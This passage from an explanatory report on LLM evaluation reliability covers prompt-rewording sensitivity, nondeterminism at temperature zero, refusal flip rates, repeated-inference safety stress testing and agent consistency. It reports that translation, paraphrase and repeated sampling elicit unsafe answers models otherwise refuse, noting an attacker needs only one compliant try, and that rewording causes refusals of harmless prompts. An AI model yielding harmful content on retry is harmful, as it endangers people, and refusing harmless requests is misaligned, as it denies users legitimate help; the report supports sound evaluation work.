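No form was the most dangerous for every model. Zhou and colleagues used 20 McNemar tests to compare each rewording with the standard form for each model. After correcting for the number of tests, they found six significant differences, five of which were reductions in unsafe answers. The one increase was for GPT-4o-mini under Chinese translation, where 24 answers became unsafe and two became safe. In many of the tests, too few answers changed between safe and unsafe to detect anything but a lopsided split, so some of the other rewordings could have had real effects.

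Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest case of a problem that averages hide. All four rewordings lowered its rate of unsafe answers, but the requests it answered unsafely differed from form to form. It handled 48 requests safely in the standard form and unsafely in at least one other. An evaluator who compared only the averages would miss these requests and conclude that the standard form was the hardest test.

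A model's *worst-case exposure*, which Zhou and colleagues call the union, is the share of requests that get an unsafe answer in at least one form. It equals one minus the strict score if a safe answer counts as correct. It was 12.9 percentage points higher than the unsafe-answer rate for the worst single form for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 3.3 to 5.4 points higher for the other models.

As with any strict score, the extra tries alone could have produced part of this gap. To check this, Zhou and colleagues sent the standard form five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 worded 98% of its repeated answers differently, but neither model gave an unsafe answer to any request it had first handled safely (0 of 370). This is good evidence that the rewordings caused the new failures in these two models. The check didn't include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest increase. It also didn't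 cover the reworded prompts, whose answers might be less stable than those to the standard form.

Zhou and colleagues offer a second argument against chance. If the five forms had failed independently, worst-case exposure would have been 26% to 58%, above the observed 12% to 28%. This argument is weaker, because random failures concentrated on the same few borderline requests would also produce exposure below the range expected under independence.

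The rewordings also made models refuse some harmless requests. In a control test with 250 harmless prompts, between 6% and 18% got an answer in the standard wording but a refusal in another. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, this effect was larger than the one on harmful requests. Rewording therefore seems to make models less predictable on both kinds of request, and a benchmark with one wording probably underestimates excessive refusals too. The harmful and harmless prompts covered different topics, so the two effects aren't closely comparable.

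These results depend on the judge model. One human annotator labeled 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The annotator and the judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 on unsafe content. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed text, although Zhou and colleagues describe the judge as stable across languages. A judge that makes slightly more mistakes outside English could create some false differences between forms.

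Rewording can also change what a request asks for. The judge rated the intent as preserved in 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language prompts, but in only 82.4% of the indirect ones. Some of the indirect prompts seemed safer because they no longer asked for anything harmful. Leaving out the prompts that had lost their original intent reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's worst-case exposure only slightly, from 27.8% to 25.9%.

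A more serious limit is that three of the four rewordings use the same machine-translation tool, so the five forms are less varied than they look. The indirect framing, which doesn't use that tool, added between 1.1 and 4.6 points of exposure on its own for the three models with published figures. All five models are also well behind the current frontier, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems now in use.

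### Whether the model or the scoring is to blame

In early work on prompt sensitivity, Sclar and colleagues, who developed FormatSpread, found that accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent prompts, according to *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues. Hua and colleagues attribute much of this sensitivity to rigid scoring.

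In multiple-choice tests, evaluators often compare the probabilities of the option labels instead of reading the model's written answer. The paper argues that, as with yes/no questions, this is unreliable if the model's answer would have started with something other than a label, because small changes to the prompt can then change which labels are most probable. On one science benchmark, changing the option labels from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four open models. When a judge model read the written answers instead, the average correlation between the model rankings under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

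A parser that recognizes equivalent expressions can also solve the problem. On a mathematics benchmark, Hua and colleagues found that rankings were as stable with such a parser as with a judge model (a correlation of 0.96 for both).

However, the same study contains evidence of real sensitivity. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 prompts. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. Correctness changed between prompts on the other 27%, though Hua and colleagues present the results as reassuring. Rigid answer matching can't be the cause of these changes, because people marked the answers. The share of questions with consistent marks was 88% on a test of short factual questions but only 52% on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions. The average scores stayed steady because most gains and losses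 canceled out.

Wording may not account for all of that 27%. Hua and colleagues don't report rerunning identical prompts, so some of the variation could be random. If each of the 12 answers to a question had an independent 2.6% chance of differing from the model's usual result, about 27% of questions would have mixed results.

Vague prompts may also cause some of the variation in results between prompts. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) note that many earlier studies used prompts that named neither the task nor the allowed answers. They compared ten such prompts with ten that gave full instructions, using three small Llama models. On MMLU, the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 43.6% with the vague prompts and 57.0% with the full instructions, and the standard deviation across prompts fell from 14.4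 points to 0.6. On a news-classification task, however, full instructions often made the results worse and less stable.

Adding two examples of each label to the prompt was often a better fix. In a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, this reduced the standard deviation for the instruction-trained LLaMA-3.1-8B from 4.0 points to 0.4, even with vague prompts. Pecher and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations and found that vague prompts barely affected the information inside the model. The problems appeared mainly in the last layers, where the model turns that information into an answer.

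Neither explanation accounts for the whole effect, because wording also matters in tests that state the allowed answers clearly. Hua and colleagues' remedy for prompt sensitivity in benchmarks relies on judge models, so Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how sensitive judge models are to the wording of their own instructions. They gave 25 judge models 880 items, each with two instructions that differed only in wording and asked for an answer from a small fixed set. They also repeated each instruction unchanged to subtract the inconsistency that judges show even when the wording stays the same.

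Rewording the prompt reduced agreement on all four of their tasks, and on two of them the effect exceeded their threshold for practical importance. The effect was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, at about three times the next largest. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also reports that rewording changed some preferences, though it tested only ten questions. Based on the majority of 20 trials per prompt, GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent prompts on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven.

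Both sides could be right about judges, because Hua and colleagues asked their judge whether an answer matched a known correct one, which is much easier than rating coherence. Their results barely changed when they switched to a second judge model, but they don't report rewording the judge's instructions.

Tests of the models themselves also find effects that are hard to explain by scoring or chance. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) studied models that look up documents before answering. When people reworded the questions without changing their meaning, accuracy fell by more than it varied across three reruns.

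How much a change of prompt affects the answers depends heavily on the model. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), models had to state which way the symbols on an eye chart were pointing. Claude gave the same answer under two prompts on every chart. Grok did so on only 42% of charts in its fast mode but on all of them in its thinking mode. Gemini's agreement fell from 75% in fast mode to 50% in thinking mode. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tested models that score recorded actions against an instruction, also found no general benefit from reasoning. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more robust to paraphrase and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less so. Larger models within a family tended to be more sensitive to paraphrase.

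Scoring problems and vague prompts therefore probably explain much of the large swings in the early studies, but changing the prompt still has a smaller effect, which varies by model. This effect is easier to see in individual answers than in averages. *TriBench-Ko* uses one-word answers, which leave little room for scoring problems, so most of its flips are probably real changes of answer.

Agents show a similar pattern. Most cope well with technical faults, but how well they handle paraphrased instructions varies substantially between models, according to Princeton University's summary of the study by Rabanser and colleagues.

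### Turning stability into a grade

In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) propose reporting stability alongside accuracy when people choose a model. They ran 13 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks under ten system prompts (standing instructions that apply to a whole conversation). The prompts asked for, say, brevity, caution or only the letter of the answer. For each model, Song and colleagues calculated the average score and the standard deviation across the ten prompts. They converted the standard deviation into a credit grade, from AAA for the most stable quarter of models to BBB for the least stable.

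The standard deviations ranged from 0.63 points for Seed-1.6-Flash to 2.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Models with similar averages could get different grades. GLM-4.5 averaged 66.8 and received AA, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 67.3 and received BBB. For a product whose instructions change often, Song and colleagues recommend choosing a stability grade first and then the model with the best average in that grade.

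They also checked that no prompt was harder for all the models. The models' average score was between 61.6 and 62.7 on nine of the ten prompts and 60.3 on the other, so most of the variation was specific to particular models.

The grades are not very reliable. Song and colleagues report no reruns of the same prompt, and each benchmark score seems to be based on only 100 questions, since every score is a whole percentage. If each answer had a 5% chance of differing from the model's usual result, random variation alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, which is the cutoff for AAA. Ten prompts are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. Kimi K2, the middle-ranked model, has a standard deviation of 1.57. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.1 to 2.9, which covers all four grades. The grades are also relative, so a model's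 grade could change when the evaluator adds other models to the comparison.

Averaging three benchmarks before measuring stability hides further variation. Seed-1.6-Flash, the most stable model overall, scored between 66% and 75% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but changes on the other two benchmarks happened to offset this. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored between 71% and 77% on MMLU-Pro under eight prompts, but 51% and 45% under the other two. A parser scored the replies, so someone would have to read them to find out whether the model chose worse answers under those two prompts or only wrote its answers in an unexpected form.

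### People also react to instructions

Prompt sensitivity looks less strange when compared with how people respond to varied instructions. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave the same varied instructions to human annotators and to five open models. The human part had two tasks, rating how offensive a text is and identifying the emotion in it. Each task had a base instruction and nine variants. Ten people answered each combination of text and instruction, and nobody saw more than one version of the instructions for a task.

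Eight of the 18 variants changed people's answers significantly. For offensiveness, these were a finer scale, labels of different intensity, added definitions, a request for a confidence score and a reversed order of labels. For emotion, they were synonyms for the labels, a typo in a label and a request to be careful. Most of these also had large effects on the models, but the request to be careful hardly affected them.

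Li, Papay and Klinger conclude that people are less sensitive than models to typos and label order, though their significance tests show that both affect people too. Each person rated 20 texts, but the tests treat all answers as independent, so some of the eight effects may not be real.

Changing the answer options is therefore a bigger change than paraphrasing the prompt, for people as well as models. The two human tasks were matters of opinion, which may have no single correct answer. Whether a summary reports a court's ruling correctly is a more definite question, and lawyers should give the same answer under any neutral wording, though a leading question might still sway some of them. Giving the *TriBench-Ko* prompts to a group of lawyers would show how much of the overcompliance is specific to models.

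### Choosing and checking the variants

The evaluator should write the variants before testing and send the same ones to every model. If the models paraphrase their own prompts, they are tested on different prompts, and a good score may reflect skill at paraphrasing. In safety tests, a model may also refuse to rephrase a harmful request or may soften it. Zhou and colleagues fixed all their prompts in advance for these reasons.

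The next task is to check that the variants mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues learned how easily this goes wrong when they had to withdraw an earlier version of their benchmark. One of its instructions had reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated disagreement for every judge. The new version runs four automatic checks on each pair of instructions:

- Both allow the same set of answers.
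- Each answer means the same thing under both, so that yes never stands for opposite conclusions.
- Both use the vocabulary of the task.
- The two are not near-duplicates.

A pair can pass all four and still differ in meaning. "Is this summary accurate?" and "Is this summary correct and complete?" both take a yes or no, but for a summary that leaves out the Supreme Court's reasoning, the right answer could be yes to the first and no to the second. So a person who knows the subject has to read the instructions. This needn't take long when a few instructions serve the whole benchmark. Bellibatlu and colleagues, for example, use only 20 for 880 items.

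Checking takes more work when the evaluator rewords every item separately. Tosato and colleagues had a language model write 100 paraphrases of each question in their personality tests, and two of the researchers then checked and improved the paraphrases. Zhou and colleagues used one judge model to decide both whether a request had kept its intent and whether the response was unsafe, so a blind spot in the judge could affect both decisions. A second judge or a human reader would make the check more independent.

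The number of variants needed depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. A small set can be enough for an average. On the science benchmark, Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results from 12 prompts as from more than 100. Estimating worst-case exposure takes more variants. In Zhou and colleagues' data, testing a single form exposed on average 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five forms. Two forms exposed 73%, three exposed 85% and four exposed 93%. Three forms may not be enough in general, because these percentages count only the failures found with five forms, and more forms might have exposed other failures.

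Two wordings, as in *TriBench-Ko*, can detect some flips but can't show whether a model is fragile in general or reacted to one odd prompt. A third and fourth wording would help if they differed by more than a synonym or two. Five paraphrases from the same tool may all miss the same weakness, so a few prompts by different writers, ideally people who would use the system, are more useful. The former judge who reviewed the instructions in *TriBench-Ko* could also have written alternatives.

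The report should print every prompt with its score, and give the worst-case score next to the number of prompts tested. Scores for leading prompts belong in a separate column. A court can reduce overcompliance by training its staff to ask neutral questions, but even well-trained staff will word the same question in different ways.

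## Repeating the identical prompt

When an evaluator sends the same prompt several times, the facts and wording stay fixed, so the source of any change in the answer depends on the temperature. Above zero, each repeat is a new random draw from the model's distribution of possible answers. At zero, the model no longer draws at random, so any variation comes from the system that runs it.

A language model gives every candidate token a score. The software divides the scores by the temperature T and converts them into probabilities:

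probability of a token = exp(score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores and so favors the leading token. Suppose a model at temperature 1 has a 60% chance of answering yes and a 40% chance of answering no. The same scores give different results at other temperatures:

| Temperature | Chance of yes | Chance that five repeats don't all match |
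|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 68% |
| 0 | 100% | 0%, apart from effects of the serving system |

To learn how a product behaves, the evaluator therefore has to repeat the prompt at the temperature that the product uses.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Rabanser and colleagues, citing 2025 work from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, list three causes of variation other than sampling: rounding in computer arithmetic, changes in how many requests a server handles at once, and the order in which a processor schedules parallel work. Together they can change an answer as follows:

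1. To score the candidates for the next token, the model multiplies and adds up long lists of numbers.
2. The processor keeps a limited number of digits and rounds as it goes, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.
3. A graphics processor splits a long sum into pieces, works on them in parallel and combines the results. The split can depend on the size of the *batch*, the group of requests that the server processes together. The same prompt may therefore go through a different order of additions at a busy hour than at a quiet one.
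4. The scores shift by tiny amounts, which matters only if two tokens are almost tied for first place.
5. If a different token wins, it becomes part of the text that the model continues from, and everything after it can change.

The arithmetic may be repeatable for a given batch, but the results look random to users because they can't see or control the other requests in the batch.

This process is more likely to start in a long answer. If each token had a 0.1% chance of switching, a 500-token answer would change about 39% of the time. Most of those changes would affect only the phrasing.

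Evaluators who run the model themselves can use the PyTorch and CUDA settings that Larsen names, which force the processor to use deterministic methods. With these settings, identical batches give identical results, but results from batches of different sizes may still differ. Engineers can remove that difference by writing the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though this usually slows it somewhat. Calculating with more digits reduces rounding errors, so the leading token changes less often, but it needs more memory and time.

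An evaluator who reaches the model through a company's API can't apply any of these fixes, so they can only repeat the prompt and report the variation. Even an evaluator who can make the test deterministic may not want to, since the deployed product will run on a server with a changing load.

Because *TriBench-Ko* runs at temperature zero, its repeat test measures the effects of the serving system and provides little evidence about a legal tool that runs at a higher temperature. The test is likely to find few such effects. One-word answers leave little room for small differences to grow, and near ties between yes and no should be rare because the false statements for this risk directly contradict a clearly established fact or legal conclusion. For example, gpt-5.4 changed its answer on only two targets. As with demographic bias, the scores for this risk therefore depend mostly on whether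 the answers are right.

### Refusals that change from one try to the next

Larsen's study of 876 harmful requests covers both kinds of variation. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B each answered every request five times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). The last number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

The study's *safety stability index* (SSI) is the share of a request's 20 answers that have the most common of the three labels (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance):

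SSI = number of answers with the most common label / 20

One request for copyrighted content received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, which gives an index of 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers have the same label.

| Model | Mean index | Unstable requests | Label changes in 20 answers | In five answers at temperature 0 | In five answers at temperature 1.0 |
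|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 6.7% | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 10.4% | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 11.8% | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 12.0% | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |

In the study's headline result, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. That range comes from the column for 20 answers, which mixes four temperatures, so a request counts as a flip even if the model always refused it at temperature zero and always partly complied at 1.0. The last two columns are closer to what a user would see by asking the same question again. On average, the label changed for 7.8% of requests at temperature zero and 19.4% at 1.0.

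Compliance did not increase with variation. The rate of full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1.0, possibly because some answers at that setting were too incoherent to help anyone.

Many of the flips also involve the middle label. The average share of requests that flip falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals, and to 17.8% if they count as compliance. The 11.4% figure is the relevant one for an evaluator who worries only about fully compliant answers.

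Requests about copyright seem to cause much of the instability. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of those about self-harm. The model may not consistently classify reproducing a protected text as harmful. But these figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The copyright, hacking and misinformation groups alone would contain 132 unstable requests, while the highest total for any model is about 125. The groups may overlap, or the figures may come from a different set of labels.

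#### Flips that come from the judge

Some of the flips came from the labeling. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge for the table above, ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so it could label the same text differently on different calls. To measure this, Larsen looked for requests to which a model had given five character-for-character identical answers at temperature zero.

Llama 3.1 8B did so for 643 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to one of them. Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 154, and the judge gave mixed labels to nine. At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero (11%) therefore came from the judge alone.

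The true share could be much higher, because this check covers less than a fifth of the requests. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876, it would produce about 51 flips without any change in the model's answers. Larsen couldn't run the check for the other two models, so the 12.0% for Qwen 3 at temperature zero could also include many false flips.

The measured flip rate also depends on the judge. Llama 3.1 70B labeled the answers of two of the models and agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them. Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 32% of requests by Llama 3.1 70B's labels and 27.3% by Claude's. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the two judges agreed, the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating the difference as judge error, because dropping disputed answers also removes borderline cases in which the model's answers really did vary.

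#### How many answers to collect

Larsen also tested how often a small sample gives the same label as the majority of all five seeds. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B, with the larger Llama model as judge:

| Answers per request | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

The study therefore recommends collecting one answer at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten if the evaluator mixes temperatures.

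This advice may be too generous for other models. For each model, the mean stability index at a single temperature is the chance that one randomly chosen answer matches the majority. At temperature zero, by the Claude judge's labels, it is 98.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 96.7% for Qwen 3 8B. All of these figures are slightly too high, because the answers in each small sample also count towards the majority they are compared with.

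A more basic problem is that the majority label isn't always what a safety evaluator needs. A model that refuses four times and complies once has a majority label of "refuse", but one user in five would still get the harmful answer, and an attacker needs to get it only once. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and request with at least one fully compliant answer, and in half of them an attacker would need two tries or fewer on average. These combinations include requests that the models answered nearly every time, so attacks on requests that a model usually refuses would take more tries.

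The models are small and well behind the current frontier, and the requests were direct, with none of the tricks attackers use. The exact rates may not carry over to larger models or other kinds of request.

### Repeating a prompt a hundred times

Five answers are enough to notice frequent changes but not to estimate how often a rare failure occurs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows from electronics, where engineers expose parts to heat and vibration to reveal weaknesses sooner. Accelerated prompt stress testing (APST) does this for language models by repeating the same prompts many times and raising the sampling temperature.

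The method treats each answer as an independent trial that fails with probability p. The number of failures in N answers then follows the *binomial distribution*:

chance of exactly k failures = C(N, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>N−k</sup>

The best estimate of p is k/N. If 5 of 100 answers fail, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%. Multiplying the estimate by the number of queries gives the expected number of failures in use.

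Broadwater first calibrated the method on one small model, Gemma 3N E4B. The model's failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature zero to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The main test used a separate set of 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, and added GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. For comparison, each model also answered every prompt three times at temperature zero, as in an ordinary benchmark.

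In the ordinary test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 and Gemma 0.978, so they looked about equally safe. With 100 repeats, GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%. That would mean about 7,800 and 19,500 failures in 100,000 queries.

Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences between models, but the extra repeats can't explain this result. Repeating a prompt makes the average more precise without changing its expected value. The ordinary test gives half a point to an answer that neither refuses clearly nor provides harmful content. Scoring the 100 answers per prompt the same way would give Gemma an average of 0.876, not 0.978, and GPT-OSS-20B 0.924, not 0.989. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, so the two tests must also have differed in some other way, perhaps in how they labeled or combined the answers.

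Repeating the prompts lowered the share with no failures for all four models. As with the strict score, this share would fall for any model that fails on some repeats of a prompt but not others.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure:

| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also counting answers without a clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
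| Also counting incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of Gemma's failures were answers that didn't clearly refuse, while most of GPT-OSS-20B's were incoherent text. An organization worried about dangerous instructions would therefore see a quite different gap between the two models than one worried about unusable output.

A model can fail less often at a higher temperature. GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8, while the other three models' rates barely changed. Testing only at zero would have made GPT-OSS-20B look worse than it is at the temperatures many products use.

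Broadwater describes independence as a practical approximation, because answers from the same server may share a cause. The approximation is especially doubtful at temperature zero, since 100 nearly identical answers contain much less information than 100 separate draws. The expected number of failures doesn't depend on independence but does depend on the mix of prompts. All 90 prompts probe safety risks, so the expected 19,500 failures apply to 100,000 queries like these, not ordinary ones.

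### The arithmetic of rare failures

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If each try fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tries is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

highest compatible rate = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

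Statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*. It works well from about 30 tries.

| Tries without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Five correct answers to one target, as in *TriBench-Ko*, would thus be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, even if the answers were sampled independently and at the temperature used in the final product.

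Small failure rates matter because a popular product gets so many more queries than a test. Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time. An evaluator who tries the prompt 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. But over 1,000 uses, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63%

If a prompt causes a failure in about 1 of every 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one failure over 3,000 uses is 95%. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of catching the failure before release therefore also needs to run the prompt about 3,000 times.

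Repeating a few prompts many times can't replace testing many prompts. Suppose a model answers 90 prompts 100 times each without failing. Applied to all 9,000 answers, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.03% on the average failure rate for these 90 prompts. But if the model either always or never fails on a given prompt, the repeats add no information, and up to about 3% of similar prompts could make it fail every time.

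Labeling errors also matter more when failures are rare. If a model fails 10 times in 10,000 answers and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones, the evaluator will count about 60 failures, of which about 50 are false. People need to read the flagged answers before anyone relies on such a rate, although this won't reveal failures that the judge missed.

### Repeating an agent's task

Agents can vary more than models that answer a single question, because a small difference in an early step can change every later one. Repeats of agent tests are also less exact. In τ-bench, for example, a language model plays the customer, so the agent may face a different conversation each time even though the task is the same.

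Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models (14 in an earlier preprint) from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on tasks from GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The team used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a booking, and left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Their protocol is to run every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allows it.

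Their *outcome consistency* depends only on how often the agent succeeds at each task. If p̂ is the share of successful runs, the variance of the outcomes is p̂(1 − p̂), which is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives:

outcome consistency = 1 − p̂(1 − p̂) / 0.25 = (2p̂ − 1)²

Each task's score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if the results split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The researchers average these scores over all tasks.

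The preprint used a slightly different formula that overestimated the variance. According to the project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, every task with mixed results received a negative score, which the software rounded up to zero. A task with four successes out of five therefore counted as no more consistent than one with three. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the current results use the corrected formula.

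The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score zero, but it averages 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three, because a few runs sometimes all succeed or all fail by chance. The Princeton researchers accept this because they want to describe the runs they observed, not estimate an underlying rate. An evaluator who wants to compare tests with different numbers of runs can instead use 2 × pairwise agreement − 1, which averages zero for this agent with any number of runs.

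#### Current results

The following table combines GAIA results from Princeton's *Benchmark* page with τ-bench results from its pages on individual models and from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google:

| Model | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench consistency | GAIA accuracy | GAIA consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 12.9% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 46.7% | 0.73 |
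| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 52.5% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 33.2% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 76.2% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 79.2% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 62.8% | 0.60 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that consistency has improved much less than accuracy. On GAIA, for example, GPT-5.5's accuracy is almost twice GPT-5.2's, but its consistency is only 0.02 higher. If each task was run five times, GPT-5.5's consistency score of 0.60 means that it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on between 42% and 63% of the tasks. The Gemini Flash models fit the conclusion less well, since their consistency on GAIA rose from 0.73 to 0.84 as their accuracy improved.

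Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash are equally consistent on GAIA, but Haiku is consistent because it fails almost every time. This complicates the finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Another possible reason is that small models more often fail the same task every time.

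The τ-bench scores also rest on very few tasks and seem to come from three runs per task, not five. Five runs of 26 tasks can't give an accuracy of 79.5%, since 103 successes out of 130 are 79.2% and 104 are 80.0%. With three runs, 62 successes out of 78 are 79.5%. The more precise consistency score of 0.829 in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* also fits three runs, with mixed results on five tasks. The 0.761 in Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* implies mixed results on seven tasks, only two more, although the two models' accuracies differ by 59 percentage points.

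An agent may reach the same outcome in each run but take different steps. Rabanser and colleagues compared the actions in each pair of runs and found that agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for consistency in the mix of actions and 0.61 for consistency in their order. The order matters if an auditor has to check that the agent verified a customer's identity before changing a booking, but not if only the final answer counts.

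Temperature settings complicate comparisons between models. Reasoning models don't let users choose a temperature, so the researchers left them at the provider's default and ran the other models at zero. The reasoning models' results may therefore include random sampling. If so, some of the apparent lag in consistency could come from the difference in settings between newer reasoning models and older models. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that scores from runs at zero may overstate how consistent the models would be in products that need a higher temperature to perform at their best.

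## Telling the effect of a change from run-to-run noise

A model that changes some of its answers when the same prompt is rerun will also change some when the evaluator rewords the prompt between runs, even if the new wording has no effect. The share of answers that change after rewording therefore includes both the effect of the wording and run-to-run noise. To separate them, the evaluator has to rerun each version unchanged and subtract the share of answers that change between those reruns.

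Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, does this with a measure called the *excess*. For two setups, A and B:

excess = disagreement between A and B − (A's test–retest disagreement + B's test–retest disagreement) / 2

The disagreement between setups A and B is the share of targets whose outcome differs between a run of A and a run of B. If each target has the same chance of each outcome under both setups, and the runs are independent, the expected excess over the disagreement between two runs of the same setup is zero.

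For a yes/no target, the formula has a simple form. If the model answers yes with probability a under setup A and b under setup B, the two setups disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Two runs of A disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), and two runs of B with probability 2b(1 − b). Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves:

expected excess = (a − b)²

| Chance of yes under A | Chance of yes under B | A against B | A rerun | B rerun | Excess in points |
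|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 48% | 48% | 48% | 0 |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 18% | 50% | 16 |
| 60% | 100% | 40% | 48% | 0% | 16 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 |

In the third row, yes is the more likely answer under both setups, but B gives it more consistently. The excess is still 16 points because A gives the other answer 40% of the time and B never does, which a user would notice. Yorke counts this difference as part of the effect of changing the setup. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the usual answer has changed should compare the majority answers over several repeats.

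The same row shows why each setup needs its own repeat. Subtracting only A's noise would give −8 points, and subtracting only B's would give 40.

The excess depends on the square of the shift in each target's chance of yes, so it does not measure the share of targets that the change affected. A rewording that raises the chance of yes by 10 points on every target has an excess of only 1 point.

### Eight sets of instructions for one judge

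Yorke applied the formula to a judge model, GPT-4.1, run at temperature zero on a pinned version. The judge compared two fixed answers, one from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini, to each of 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. It rated each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, on a five-step scale from −2 to 2. A positive average of the two ratings counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative average as a loss and zero as a tie.

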